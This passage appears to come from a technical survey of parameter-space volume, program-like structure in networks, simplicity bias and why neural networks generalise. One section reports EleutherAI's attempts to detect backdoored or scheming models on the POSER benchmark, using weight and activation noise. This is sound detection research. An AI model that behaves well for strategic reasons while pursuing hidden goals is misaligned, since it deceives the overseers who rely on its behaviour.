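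The estimated volume dropped rapidly early in training and then kept falling smoothly. It declined similarly for an image classifier. This fits the idea that a network becomes more complex as it learns. However, the Gaussian density also falls when weights grow, so larger weights alone could explain some of the decline.

Description length links volume to complexity. Suppose a sender and a receiver share an endless list of random weight settings. The sender can describe a network by giving the position of the first setting on the list that behaves like it. If a random setting does so with probability P, writing down that position takes about log₂(1/P) bits. A probability of 1 in 1,000 gives about 10 bits, and a smaller region needs a longer description.

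For Pythia 31M, the volume estimate corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per weight. Storing each weight as a 32-bit number takes fewer bits, so this can't be the shortest description. Either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or the initialisation distribution is a poor code for trained weights. The LLC estimates for Pythia models, by contrast, imply far too few bits.

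Grokking raises another difficulty for this interpretation. Fan and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 97 and measured their regions with a loss threshold of 0.01. The volume shrank steadily throughout training, including when test accuracy suddenly rose. If a smaller volume means a longer description, the networks became more complex as they began to generalise. In earlier compression experiments, which Fan and colleagues cite, networks became simpler during grokking, and Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC fell at that stage. Fan and colleagues conclude that flatness is only loosely related to complexity.

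### Deliberately poisoned networks

Researchers can test whether volume tracks generalisation by training networks to generalise badly. Huang and colleagues did this with a "poisoned" loss:

(1 − β) · average of −log p + β · average of −log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The first average is over the training set and the second over extra examples from the same source. The second term rewards wrong answers, and β sets its weight. On house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but their test accuracies were 97.1% and 28.2%. As the test accuracy fell with stronger poisoning, so did the radii of the regions.

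Fan and colleagues instead added mislabelled images to the training set. This also gave smaller regions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, measured by the loss on the original images alone. Adding mislabelled images amounting to about 3% of the training set was enough to make a noticeable difference, although CIFAR-10 had a few exceptions when the proportion was low.

The EleutherAI team repeated the first kind of test with a ConvNeXt image classifier of 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume by the end of training, with or without preconditioning. This was true on held-out images and on the clean part of the training data, where the two networks performed equally well. The estimator detected a difference that accuracy on those images didn't show, without access to the poisoned examples.

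For much of the run, the poisoned network had the larger volume, perhaps because the conflicting goals slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only late in training, at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the held-out and poisoned images also began to diverge strongly. A single measurement before then would have been misleading. Both estimates are lower bounds, so the network with the smaller estimate doesn't necessarily have the smaller true volume.

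### How far off are the estimates?

Nobody knows how far the estimates for networks of this size fall below the true volume. They leave out any part of the region that a straight line from the starting network can't reach without leaving the region, such as most of a long curved valley. They also leave out copies of the network with its neurons reordered, but including even 10²¹⁵ copies would add at most 215 orders of magnitude, which is negligible next to errors of millions of orders of magnitude.

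Another reason for caution is that the estimated volume grows roughly as c^(d/2) over a wide range of thresholds c. This would mean an LLC of d/2 and no degeneracy, but published LLC estimates are far lower. The EleutherAI team suggests two explanations: the KL divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, and the Gaussian limits how much the flat directions contribute.

The estimator could also produce this result. Suppose 500 of 1,000 directions are free and the KL divergence rises quadratically in the others. The region's true volume under a Gaussian then shrinks as c²⁵⁰ for small c. But nearly every random line has a large component along the 500 constrained directions, so the distance to the threshold is proportional to √c and the estimate shrinks as c⁵⁰⁰. A slope of d/2 is therefore weak evidence that the region lacks degeneracy.

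Even without these errors, the LLC and local volume could rank networks differently, because only local volume depends on the constant C. C doesn't matter in the limit of infinite data, but with finite data a large region with a slightly higher λ can outweigh a small one with a lower λ.

### Estimators that don't need straight lines

Physicists face a similar problem when they measure the set of starting positions from which soft spheres settle into the same packing. In *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016) start with a small region of known volume inside the set, run a series of simulations within the set, and combine the volume ratios between them. This method works for any shape and gives the statistical error. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) explains that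 random walks work better in regions with long, thin "tentacles". Each step stays close to the last, so a walk can follow a tentacle that independent random samples would almost always miss.

In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) apply a related idea to trained networks. They fix a distance from the network and estimate how much of the sphere at that distance has low loss, whether or not a straight low-loss path leads there. Each point on the sphere counts in proportion to e^(−100L), where L is the loss plus a penalty on large weights, so there is no sharp threshold. To compute the estimate, they start with random points on the sphere and increase the influence of L in stages, copying points with lower L, dropping those with higher L and moving the remaining points around the sphere.

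The method was tested on a perceptron, a model with a single layer of weights, for which statistical physics gives an exact answer in the limit of infinite size. As the number of weights rose from 40 to 320, the estimates approached the theoretical curve. Published checks of the star-shaped estimator against known answers cover only simple shapes.

Bae and Jeong then studied networks with about 2,500 weights. When nearby training examples had more mixed labels, the low-loss share of the sphere shrank faster close to the network, but further out it shrank at a similar slow rate for all datasets. With heavily randomised labels on digit images, the share rose again over part of the range. This requires the loss to fall with distance along some lines. A method that stops where a line first crosses the threshold misses any low-loss settings beyond that point. However, Bae and Jeong didn't test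 whether their method works on networks as large as Pythia 31M, which has more than 10,000 times as many weights.

### Can volume reveal hidden behaviour?

The EleutherAI team hoped that local volume could help detect backdoors or scheming, where a model behaves well for strategic reasons while pursuing other goals. A model that does extra hidden reasoning might be more complex and so more sensitive to random changes in its weights.

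EleutherAI tested this on POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned. When the researchers added noise to the weights, the misaligned models on average changed their behaviour slightly less than the aligned ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The difference was too small to separate the two groups well. Adding noise to the activations separated them much better. At high noise levels, the misaligned models changed more than the aligned ones, as in the original POSER work. The two kinds of noise still gave conflicting results when applied at the same layer.

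A second experiment tested whether local volume could flag individual inputs that a model handles unusually. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Treating inputs with small local volumes as anomalous scored 0.38. A version that compared the radii in a fixed set of directions with those for trusted inputs scored 0.57. The best activation-based detector scored 0.76.

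EleutherAI also looked for a link between volume and learning. In untrained networks, more layers and larger weights did not lead to smaller volumes, although earlier work had associated both with more complex functions. In networks trained on modular addition, volume generally fell during training but did not predict which networks would generalise. ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

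After these results, EleutherAI stopped working on local volume and turned to data attribution, which studies how a model's behaviour depends on its training examples. Its researchers argued that people can interpret training examples but not individual parameters.

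## Do parameter settings amount to programs, and what do most of them compute?

The weights of a trained network may together encode a program, even if nobody can interpret any one weight on its own. Some machine learning researchers think they do, and that deep learning works because training searches a continuous space of programs for a simple one that explains the data. They call this idea the program synthesis hypothesis.

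Supporters of the hypothesis use "program" to mean a computation made of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without that limit, a single piece could be a lookup table that lists the answer for every possible input. Every neural network is trivially made of simple pieces, since a computer can run it, so the hypothesis has to be about what training adds. Supporters compare the architecture to a programmable chip, which can become many different circuits, and the weights to the configuration that selects one of them.

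### The evidence for programs

The most direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The training data contained only sums and their answers. At first the network only memorised these, and its weights had little visible structure. Around the time it began to answer new sums correctly, the weights came to represent the numbers as points on circles and to combine their sines and cosines using the standard formulas for adding angles.

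Larger networks have parts like this too. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Chris Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head detector back to units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car detector combined units for wheels, windows and car bodies. The same edge detectors fed into many object detectors, much as programmers reuse a subroutine.

There is also an argument from efficient computation. A well-known theorem says that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but "enough" can be absurdly many. Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that any continuous method for approximating all functions of d variables to within ε needs at least about

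ε^(−d/r)

parameters, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With 100 variables, r = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁵⁰. Images have far more than 100 pixels, and networks with millions of parameters classify them well, so the functions they learn must be special in some way.

Supporters of the view that parameter settings amount to programs think the tasks networks can perform are special because they have efficient programs. A network can copy any circuit of logic gates, gate by gate. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate and ReLU(1 − x) is a NOT gate, and these two are enough to build every other gate. A task with a small circuit therefore also has a small network. Depth seems to matter too, since some functions that deep networks compute with few units would take exponentially many units in a shallow network, which lacks the layers for intermediate steps.

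This shows that networks can represent efficient programs, but not that training finds them. The lower bound also doesn't establish what kind of structure real tasks have, which could be something other than a sequence of steps. Many of the functions that separate deep from shallow networks are artificial examples such as sawtooth waves.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

Programs are discrete, but weights vary continuously. In the network abx, moving along the hyperbola ab = 6 from (2, 3) to (3, 2) changes the intermediate value smoothly from 3x to 2x, and at no point does one program end and another begin. The same problem arises on any path between two networks that work differently. Supporters accept that the hypothesis needs a geometric definition of a program and that nobody has one yet.

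They also have not explained how training could find good programs so quickly. Their theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which weights every program that could have produced the data by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. No computer can do this exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and most useful programs are longer than that. Gradient descent uses only the local slope of the loss. If it achieves something similar to Solomonoff induction, simple programs must somehow lie along downhill paths, but this is speculation.

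Critics object to the name "program synthesis", which has referred to a field of computer science for about 60 years. One of that field's basic methods is to try every program in turn, and supporters of the hypothesis had used the word "synthesis" partly to mean that training *doesn't* do this. After this was cleared up, one critic found the claim almost too obvious to need defending. The critic expected networks to be fairly modular but with a lot of messy coupling, and simple but not the simplest possible, like biological systems or artificially evolved programs.

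The comparison with Solomonoff induction is more contentious. Gradient descent works by a very different mechanism, so a result about one may not apply to the other. Some sceptics also doubt that there is any objective fact about which algorithm a network runs, beyond its weights and the function they compute.

Very few networks have been reverse-engineered as completely as the modular addition transformer, and most of those are small. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that researchers may be analysing networks at the wrong level. When neuroscientists applied their usual methods to a microprocessor that ran arcade games, they learned little about how it worked, although it was certainly running programs. This is a fair reason not to count every messy network against the hypothesis. But if clean circuits support the hypothesis and messy ones don't count against it, it can't be tested until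 it makes a sharper prediction.

### A program as a point on a loss surface

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) try to make the idea precise by starting from programs instead of neural networks. They place Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, in a continuous parameter space. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a Turing machine has a rule that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. In the continuous version, each entry in a rule is a probability distribution, as if the computer running the machine sometimes misread its code.

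The main example, detectA, decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It starts in the state "reject", moves right past any Bs, and switches permanently to "accept" when it finds an A. It has six rules, one for each combination of its three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states. Each rule has five free probabilities, so the parameter space has 30 dimensions.

Murfet and Troiani study the average squared probability of a wrong answer, H, which has the same zeros and the same learning coefficient as the machine's KL divergence from the truth. For each possible misreading i and input x, let g_i(x) be the number of moments in the run at which that single misreading would make the final answer wrong. The second derivatives of H at the error-free machine are then

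½ ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = average over x of g_i(x) g_j(x).

They worked this out for detectA running for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. For 24 of the 30 misreadings, g is zero on every input. For example, it makes no difference which symbol the machine writes when it first finds an A, because it never leaves "accept" afterwards. Of the other six, three affect only the input BA, so their effects are proportional and together they add only one curved direction. The six misreadings therefore give four curved directions out of 30. One of these is the misreading that would make the machine return to "reject" after finding an A, which is where one would expect it to be fragile.

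The loss is flat only to second order, as w⁴ is at w = 0, because two misreadings together can still make the answer wrong. If only the 24 individually harmless misreadings can vary, the learning coefficient is at most 6, whereas a loss quadratic in all 24 directions would give 12. More generally, a machine that corrects its own errors has a flatter loss and so tends to have a lower coefficient.

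The geometry can therefore depend on how a program works, even among programs that compute the same function. If two correct machines have coefficients that differ by 1, a Bayesian learner with 1,000 examples favours the neighbourhood of the more degenerate machine by about 1,000 to 1, according to the free energy formula without its smaller terms.

This only partly answers the sceptics who doubt that there is a fact about which algorithm is running. Murfet and Troiani stress that the geometry depends on the universal machine that executes the code. If that machine replaced part of the calculation with a stored table, the structure of that part would disappear from the loss. They think internal structure belongs to the code together with the way it is run. In a neural network, the architecture determines how the weights are run, which removes some of the freedom. But Murfet and Troiani chose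 their continuous version so that small changes in the parameters would correspond to meaningful errors in the computation, and they say that most continuous versions would lack this property. It is a hypothesis that neural networks have it.

### A link with the shortest description

The learning coefficient also appears in Solomonoff's theory. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, let M(z) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the data z, so −log M(z) is the length of the ideal code for z. For n independent examples, they prove that under certain conditions

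−log M ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where L is the average loss of the best parameter setting on those examples, λ the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. The right-hand side is the free energy from singular learning theory.

The proof builds a program that imitates a Bayesian learner. The program picks a region of parameter space at random according to the prior, then generates data one point at a time, using the setting at the region's centre and randomly narrowing the region after each point. By step t the region is small enough that using its centre instead of an exact setting changes the log probability by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 however long the data is, so the program's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. Since this program is one of those that count towards M, the ideal code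 can't be much longer than the learner's.

The theorem gives an upper bound, so a much shorter program unrelated to the model may exist. The bounded term also includes the length of the description of the architecture and the prior. The theorem is about averaging over the whole parameter space, which gradient descent doesn't do. The theorem shows that degeneracy and description length are compatible measures of simplicity, but not that training finds short programs.

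### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task can learn different programs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of small transformer trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which weights every earlier position equally whatever the input. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, with the number a at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59, but they then used the angles differently.

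The network with ordinary attention used an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, the same one that Nanda and colleagues had found:

1. Put a and b on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the point at the angle w(a + b), using cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

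With constant attention the network can't easily multiply its two inputs. It used the Pizza algorithm instead, which works inside the circle:

1. Put a and b on the circle.
2. Take the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre.
3. Work out which line the midpoint is on, and give each answer c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

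The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both come to 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.97 for 12 + 1 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 10 + 4, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the Pizza gives every answer a score of zero.

Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network reached 100%.

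Two tests distinguish the Pizza algorithm from the Clock. In the Pizza, a and b affect the scores in the same way, so the gradients with respect to the two inputs should match. Their average similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the other network. The Pizza's scores also depend on the difference between a and b, and the scores of the network with constant attention clearly did too. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

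Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network to see what lies between the two algorithms. They found sharp transitions from one algorithm to the other, many networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and some that used neither algorithm and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Each network was trained separately with its own settings, so the transitions are between training runs and don't show where the program changes along a path through a single parameter space.

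Later papers question whether Clock and Pizza are really two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that a pair of numbers on a circle is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and that addition maps this torus to a circle. It proposes that Clock and Pizza networks compute the same map through different intermediate shapes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In both kinds of network, separate groups of units each narrow down the answer, and the network adds their outputs together.

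These descriptions are consistent with the measurements. The Clock and the Pizza have a lot in common, but they also differ in measurable ways, such as the low scores for opposite numbers. Whether they count as one program or two depends on how much detail the description includes. This supports the sceptics' view that a network has no single correct label, but some descriptions are still better than others, since the Clock formula clearly fits one of these networks worse than the Pizza formula does.

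### What a random setting computes

These networks had all been trained, but most of the parameter space is far from any trained network. To learn what a typical point computes on small yes-or-no tasks, researchers can draw weights at random and count the resulting functions.

The main experiment, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a single binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The largest sample had 10¹⁰ random parameter settings, and some functions appeared in it many times. If every function were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats.

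The function at rank r, counting from the most common, had a probability close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r).

By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of draws. If the formula also holds for the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of 10¹⁰ draws can only confirm the first ten or so. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

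The common functions were all simple. As a measure of simplicity, the experiment wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and estimated how far a standard method (Lempel–Ziv) could compress it. The results fit a general bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated description length of f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. Every extra bit of description lowers the maximum probability by the same factor, 2^a.

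The bound holds because common functions are easy to describe. If the architecture and the weight distribution have short descriptions, we can use them to list all functions in order of probability. A code that gives shorter names to more common functions needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for a function f, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the architecture and weight distribution. A function that needs a long description therefore can't be common.

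This argument shows that if some functions are much more common than others, the common ones must be simple. It doesn't prove that networks favour simple functions, or that every simple function is common. The parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones in its input is odd, takes one line to define, but its output changes whenever a single bit changes. By measures of complexity based on this sensitivity, it is as complex as a function can be.

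The experiment also counts functions without regard to how the network computes them. P(f) sums over all programs that compute f, so a bias towards simple functions isn't yet evidence for a bias towards simple mechanisms.

### When random networks are complex

The bias depends on the activation function and the size of the weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with ten layers of 40 tanh units, drawing the weights from Gaussians whose width σ ranged from 1 to 8, with 10⁸ draws for each value of σ. Simple functions became less common as σ increased, and at σ = 8 most draws gave complex ones. Increasing σ moves a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. With ReLU, changing σ had hardly any effect on the bias.

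ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry. If the network has no biases, multiplying every weight by the same positive number only rescales the output, so no yes-or-no answer changes. Rescaling the weights of a tanh network can change its answers, because a tanh unit is nearly linear when its weights are small and acts like a switch from −1 to 1 when they are large.

Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average function. Most draws can still be complex because, as Mingard and colleagues point out, the number of functions also grows with complexity. There are about 2^K functions with a description of K bits. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is close to what they found at σ = 1.

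Each simple function can be more likely than each complex one, yet a random parameter setting can still typically compute a complex function. This happens when the bias towards simplicity is too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K bits, so if the probability of each falls only as 2^(−0.9K), their total probability grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions that need 100 more bits are then about 1,000 times as common as a group, although each of them is far rarer.

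The difference persisted after training. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly. For simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 tended to learn functions more complex than the target and made many more mistakes on the remaining inputs than the networks with σ = 1. For very complex targets, both did badly. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse with larger σ. For those networks, the researchers could sample random functions but couldn't list them all.

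### How often is the output constant?

The simplest functions give the same answer to every input. For very wide ReLU networks with no biases, we can calculate how often this nearly happens. ReLU never returns a negative number, so the activations for different inputs all point in broadly similar directions, and each layer brings them closer together. If the activations for two inputs are at an angle θ, the angle θ′ after the next layer is given by

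cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

A random output unit then gives the two inputs different labels with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them after the last hidden layer. The table is for many unrelated inputs that all start at right angles to each other.

| Hidden layers | Chance that two inputs get the same label | Draws that give at least 99% of inputs the same label |
|---|---|---|
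| 1 | 60% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 66% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 76% | 16% |
| 10 | 84% | 37% |

The share of parameter space that computes near-constant functions depends on the depth, activation function, weight distribution and inputs. These functions are rare in shallow networks but make up over a third of random draws at ten layers. Real images resemble each other more than the inputs used here do, which would make the share higher. Chaotic tanh networks push similar inputs apart, which makes it lower.

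### Simple is not the same as useful

Parameter settings are more likely to compute simple functions, but whether a function is useful depends on the task. A network that always answers "no" is as simple as a network can be, and it is useless for almost every task. It can still look accurate if the task is to detect whether all seven input bits are 1, because it is right on 127 of the 128 inputs.

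Random settings can be useless in very different ways. Constant networks give the same output for every input, and near-constant ones almost do. The output of noisy networks depends on the input, but in a way unrelated to the task. They can give unrelated answers to similar inputs, as in the chaotic regime, although they always give the same answer to the same input. Measuring complexity easily separates constant networks from noisy ones, because constant networks have very short descriptions and noisy ones have very long descriptions. Measuring accuracy may not separate them, because both are right about half the time on a task with two equally common answers.

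Memorising networks, such as the modular addition transformer before it grokked, are right on the training examples and no better than chance on others. They are easy to mistake for useful networks because both have a low training loss. Randomly drawn parameters almost never produce a memorising network unless the dataset is very small, but training can produce one even when the labels are random.

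A setting may also fall outside these three kinds and compute a clear rule for some other task, such as copying its first input bit. Training examples soon rule out most such settings, along with the constant ones and nearly all the noisy ones, but they can't rule out memorisation. In the experiment with seven input bits, 2⁶⁴ functions, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, agree with any given set of 64 training examples. As Mingard and colleagues point out, a learner that picked among them with equal probability would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

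## Among settings that fit the training data, how many generalise?

Some functions take up far more of the parameter space than others, so picking weights at random favours those functions. Most of the settings that fit a training set could therefore compute simple functions that also work on new data. According to the volume hypothesis, this is the main reason why neural networks generalise. Gradient descent would then need no bias towards solutions that generalise, since almost any method that fits the training data would probably find one.

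The rival explanation is that gradient descent itself tends to find solutions that generalise, an effect known as its implicit bias. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that it has such a bias for linear classifiers. If a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, the one furthest from the nearest training examples.

Both explanations can be partly right. If typical settings that fit the training data classify 80% of new examples correctly and trained networks classify 95% correctly, the parameter space accounts for much of the success and gradient descent adds the rest. Most experiments therefore compare these two accuracies. In this debate, "volume" usually means the total probability of all fitting settings with a given test accuracy, wherever they lie, while "local volume" covers only the region around one network.

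### Guess and Check

The most direct test is Guess and Check, which draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until a network fits. The result is a random sample from the settings that fit, so its average test accuracy is that of a typical setting that fits.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, outline why such a crude method can work. Let p be the probability that a single guess computes the right function. Such a guess always fits the data, so the method needs at most 1/p guesses on average and tries at most about 1/p different functions. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance of ending with a function at least that bad is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to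 have

n ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)]/ε

examples. If p is one in a billion, about 250 examples give 99% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. If p is one in a billion billion, about 460 are enough. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. What matters is how common the right function is, and simple functions can be common even in very large networks.

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but the number of guesses can grow with 1/p itself, which limits Guess and Check to tiny tasks. A function that assigns labels at random has a chance of about 1 in 4 billion of fitting 32 examples with two classes, and 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ of fitting 600 examples with ten classes.

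### Guessing against gradient descent

Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran this test in *Loss landscape is all you need*, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training examples. They used LeNet, a small image classifier, with over 10,000 weights, and drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. A network of this size can classify all the training images correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the randomly drawn networks that fit the training images did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD, and better than linear models.

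For this comparison, Chiang and colleagues grouped networks with similar training losses into bins and compared test accuracies only within each bin. They normalised the weights first, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a large number lowers the loss without changing any classification. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guessed networks have higher losses. Guessing was too slow for larger training sets, so the team used other search methods that need no gradients. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained by SGD, but these methods don't sample fitting settings at random, so the results test the volume hypothesis only indirectly.

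Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two methods function by function, identifying each function by the labels it gave to a fixed set of test inputs. The tasks involved sorting data such as images, film reviews and radar signals into two classes. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each function appeared. Guessing would have taken far too long, so they estimated how often each function would appear among random networks that fit the training data, using a Gaussian process, which describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

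The two sets of frequencies were closely correlated. The estimated probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions among the few with the highest probabilities. Changing the optimiser or batch size shifted the frequencies slightly. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner and the parameter-function map is the main source of good generalisation.

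Their evidence has two gaps. The Gaussian process is only an approximation for networks of finite width, although the researchers used fairly wide layers to reduce the error. They also stopped most training runs as soon as the network classified every training example correctly, and further training can change the solution.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that Chiang and colleagues put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from weights between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss and its gradient are already close to zero. Training then practically stops, even if the decision boundary is very close to some examples.

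Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 examples to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that uses smaller starting weights in wider layers, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy stayed about the same, because the scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect which class the network predicts. When SGD started from guessed weights that already fitted the data, it also improved almost every network.

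These results contradict the strong form of the volume hypothesis, at least for very small datasets. Only a small share of the settings that fitted the training data generalised well, and SGD consistently found settings in that share. But the guessed networks still did far better than chance (about 50%), so the architecture contributed a good deal to generalisation.

### Does a bigger network help?

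Chiang and colleagues also reported that Guess and Check improves as networks get wider. Peleg and Hein traced this to how the losses were normalised. Within a bin of the original normalised loss, the accuracy of guessed networks rose with width. When they instead divided each output by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, accuracy within a bin fell with width. The average accuracy over all guessed networks doesn't depend on the normalisation, and it hardly changed with width in most tests. SGD improved with width and found solutions with larger margins.

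Adding layers made Guess and Check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Peleg and Hein took this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. Another possible reason is that random deep ReLU networks often give nearly all inputs the same label, which prevents them from fitting two equally common classes.

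*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies width and depth in a simpler model, matrix factorisation. The task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The model represents this matrix as a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. In the experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and the model was given 15 measurements, so infinitely many matrices fitted. But the hidden matrix had rank one, meaning all its rows were multiples of a single row. A 5 × 5 matrix of this kind has only nine free numbers, so a strong preference for low rank could make up for the missing measurements.

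Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check gets worse with width if the activation function is antisymmetric, like tanh, or if there is none. As the layers get wider, the entries of a random product behave more and more like independent Gaussian numbers. In the limit, the measurements give no information about the parts of the matrix they don't cover, so Guess and Check is no more likely to generalise than a single random draw that ignores the training data. By an earlier theorem, gradient descent from small starting weights can recover the matrix in the two-layer case without an activation function. In that case, the implicit bias of gradient descent is necessary for generalisation.

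Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. For a rank-one target and a normalised Gaussian prior, Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance that a setting fails to generalise, given that it fits the training data, falls at least as fast as 1/depth. Their experiments showed the same effects of width and depth, including with leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover.

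Depth helps in matrix factorisation because it favours rank-one matrices and the right answer has rank one. This need not contradict the experiments of Peleg and Hein, which used a different task. The same bias could be harmful if the target had a higher rank. The theorem about width fixes the allowed training loss in advance, so it doesn't rule out that, at any given width, Guess and Check would work with a much stricter threshold.

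Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for ReLU networks. They draw the weights uniformly from a bounded interval, keep only the settings that fit n examples to within a small tolerance, and assume that some small network computes nearly the right function. If the large network has width W and depth D, and the small one has width w and depth d, the share of new inputs on which a random fitting setting misses the tolerance is at most about

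wdWD/n,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The large network has about W²D parameters, so if the small network is much narrower, the bound can be far better than one based on the parameter count.

The proof embeds the small network in the large one. Suppose the large network's layers are 100 units wide, with 10,000 weights between one layer and the next, and the small network needs only five units per layer. If the 95 spare units have strongly negative biases and small weights from the five working units, they always output zero. The 9,500 weights that leave the spare units can then take any value in the interval without affecting the output. Only the other 500 weights and the biases are constrained. So if one small network works, a large volume of parameter settings for the large network behave almost identically to it.

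The bound grows with W, so it eventually becomes useless if the network gets wider and the dataset doesn't grow. It therefore doesn't conflict with the theorem about matrix factorisation. Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. If a fixed share is wrong, the bound on the error rate includes a term of about W times that share. At a width of 100, even 1% of wrong labels makes the bound trivial.

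### Measuring volume without guessing

For larger training sets, researchers have used methods that physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among settings with no training errors, those with the largest volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

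In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used molecular simulation to estimate entropy, the logarithm of the volume of settings with a given training loss and test performance, in four machine learning tasks. At low training loss, the settings with the highest entropy generally did better on new data than the networks found by SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis more strongly than the results of Chiang and colleagues do. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

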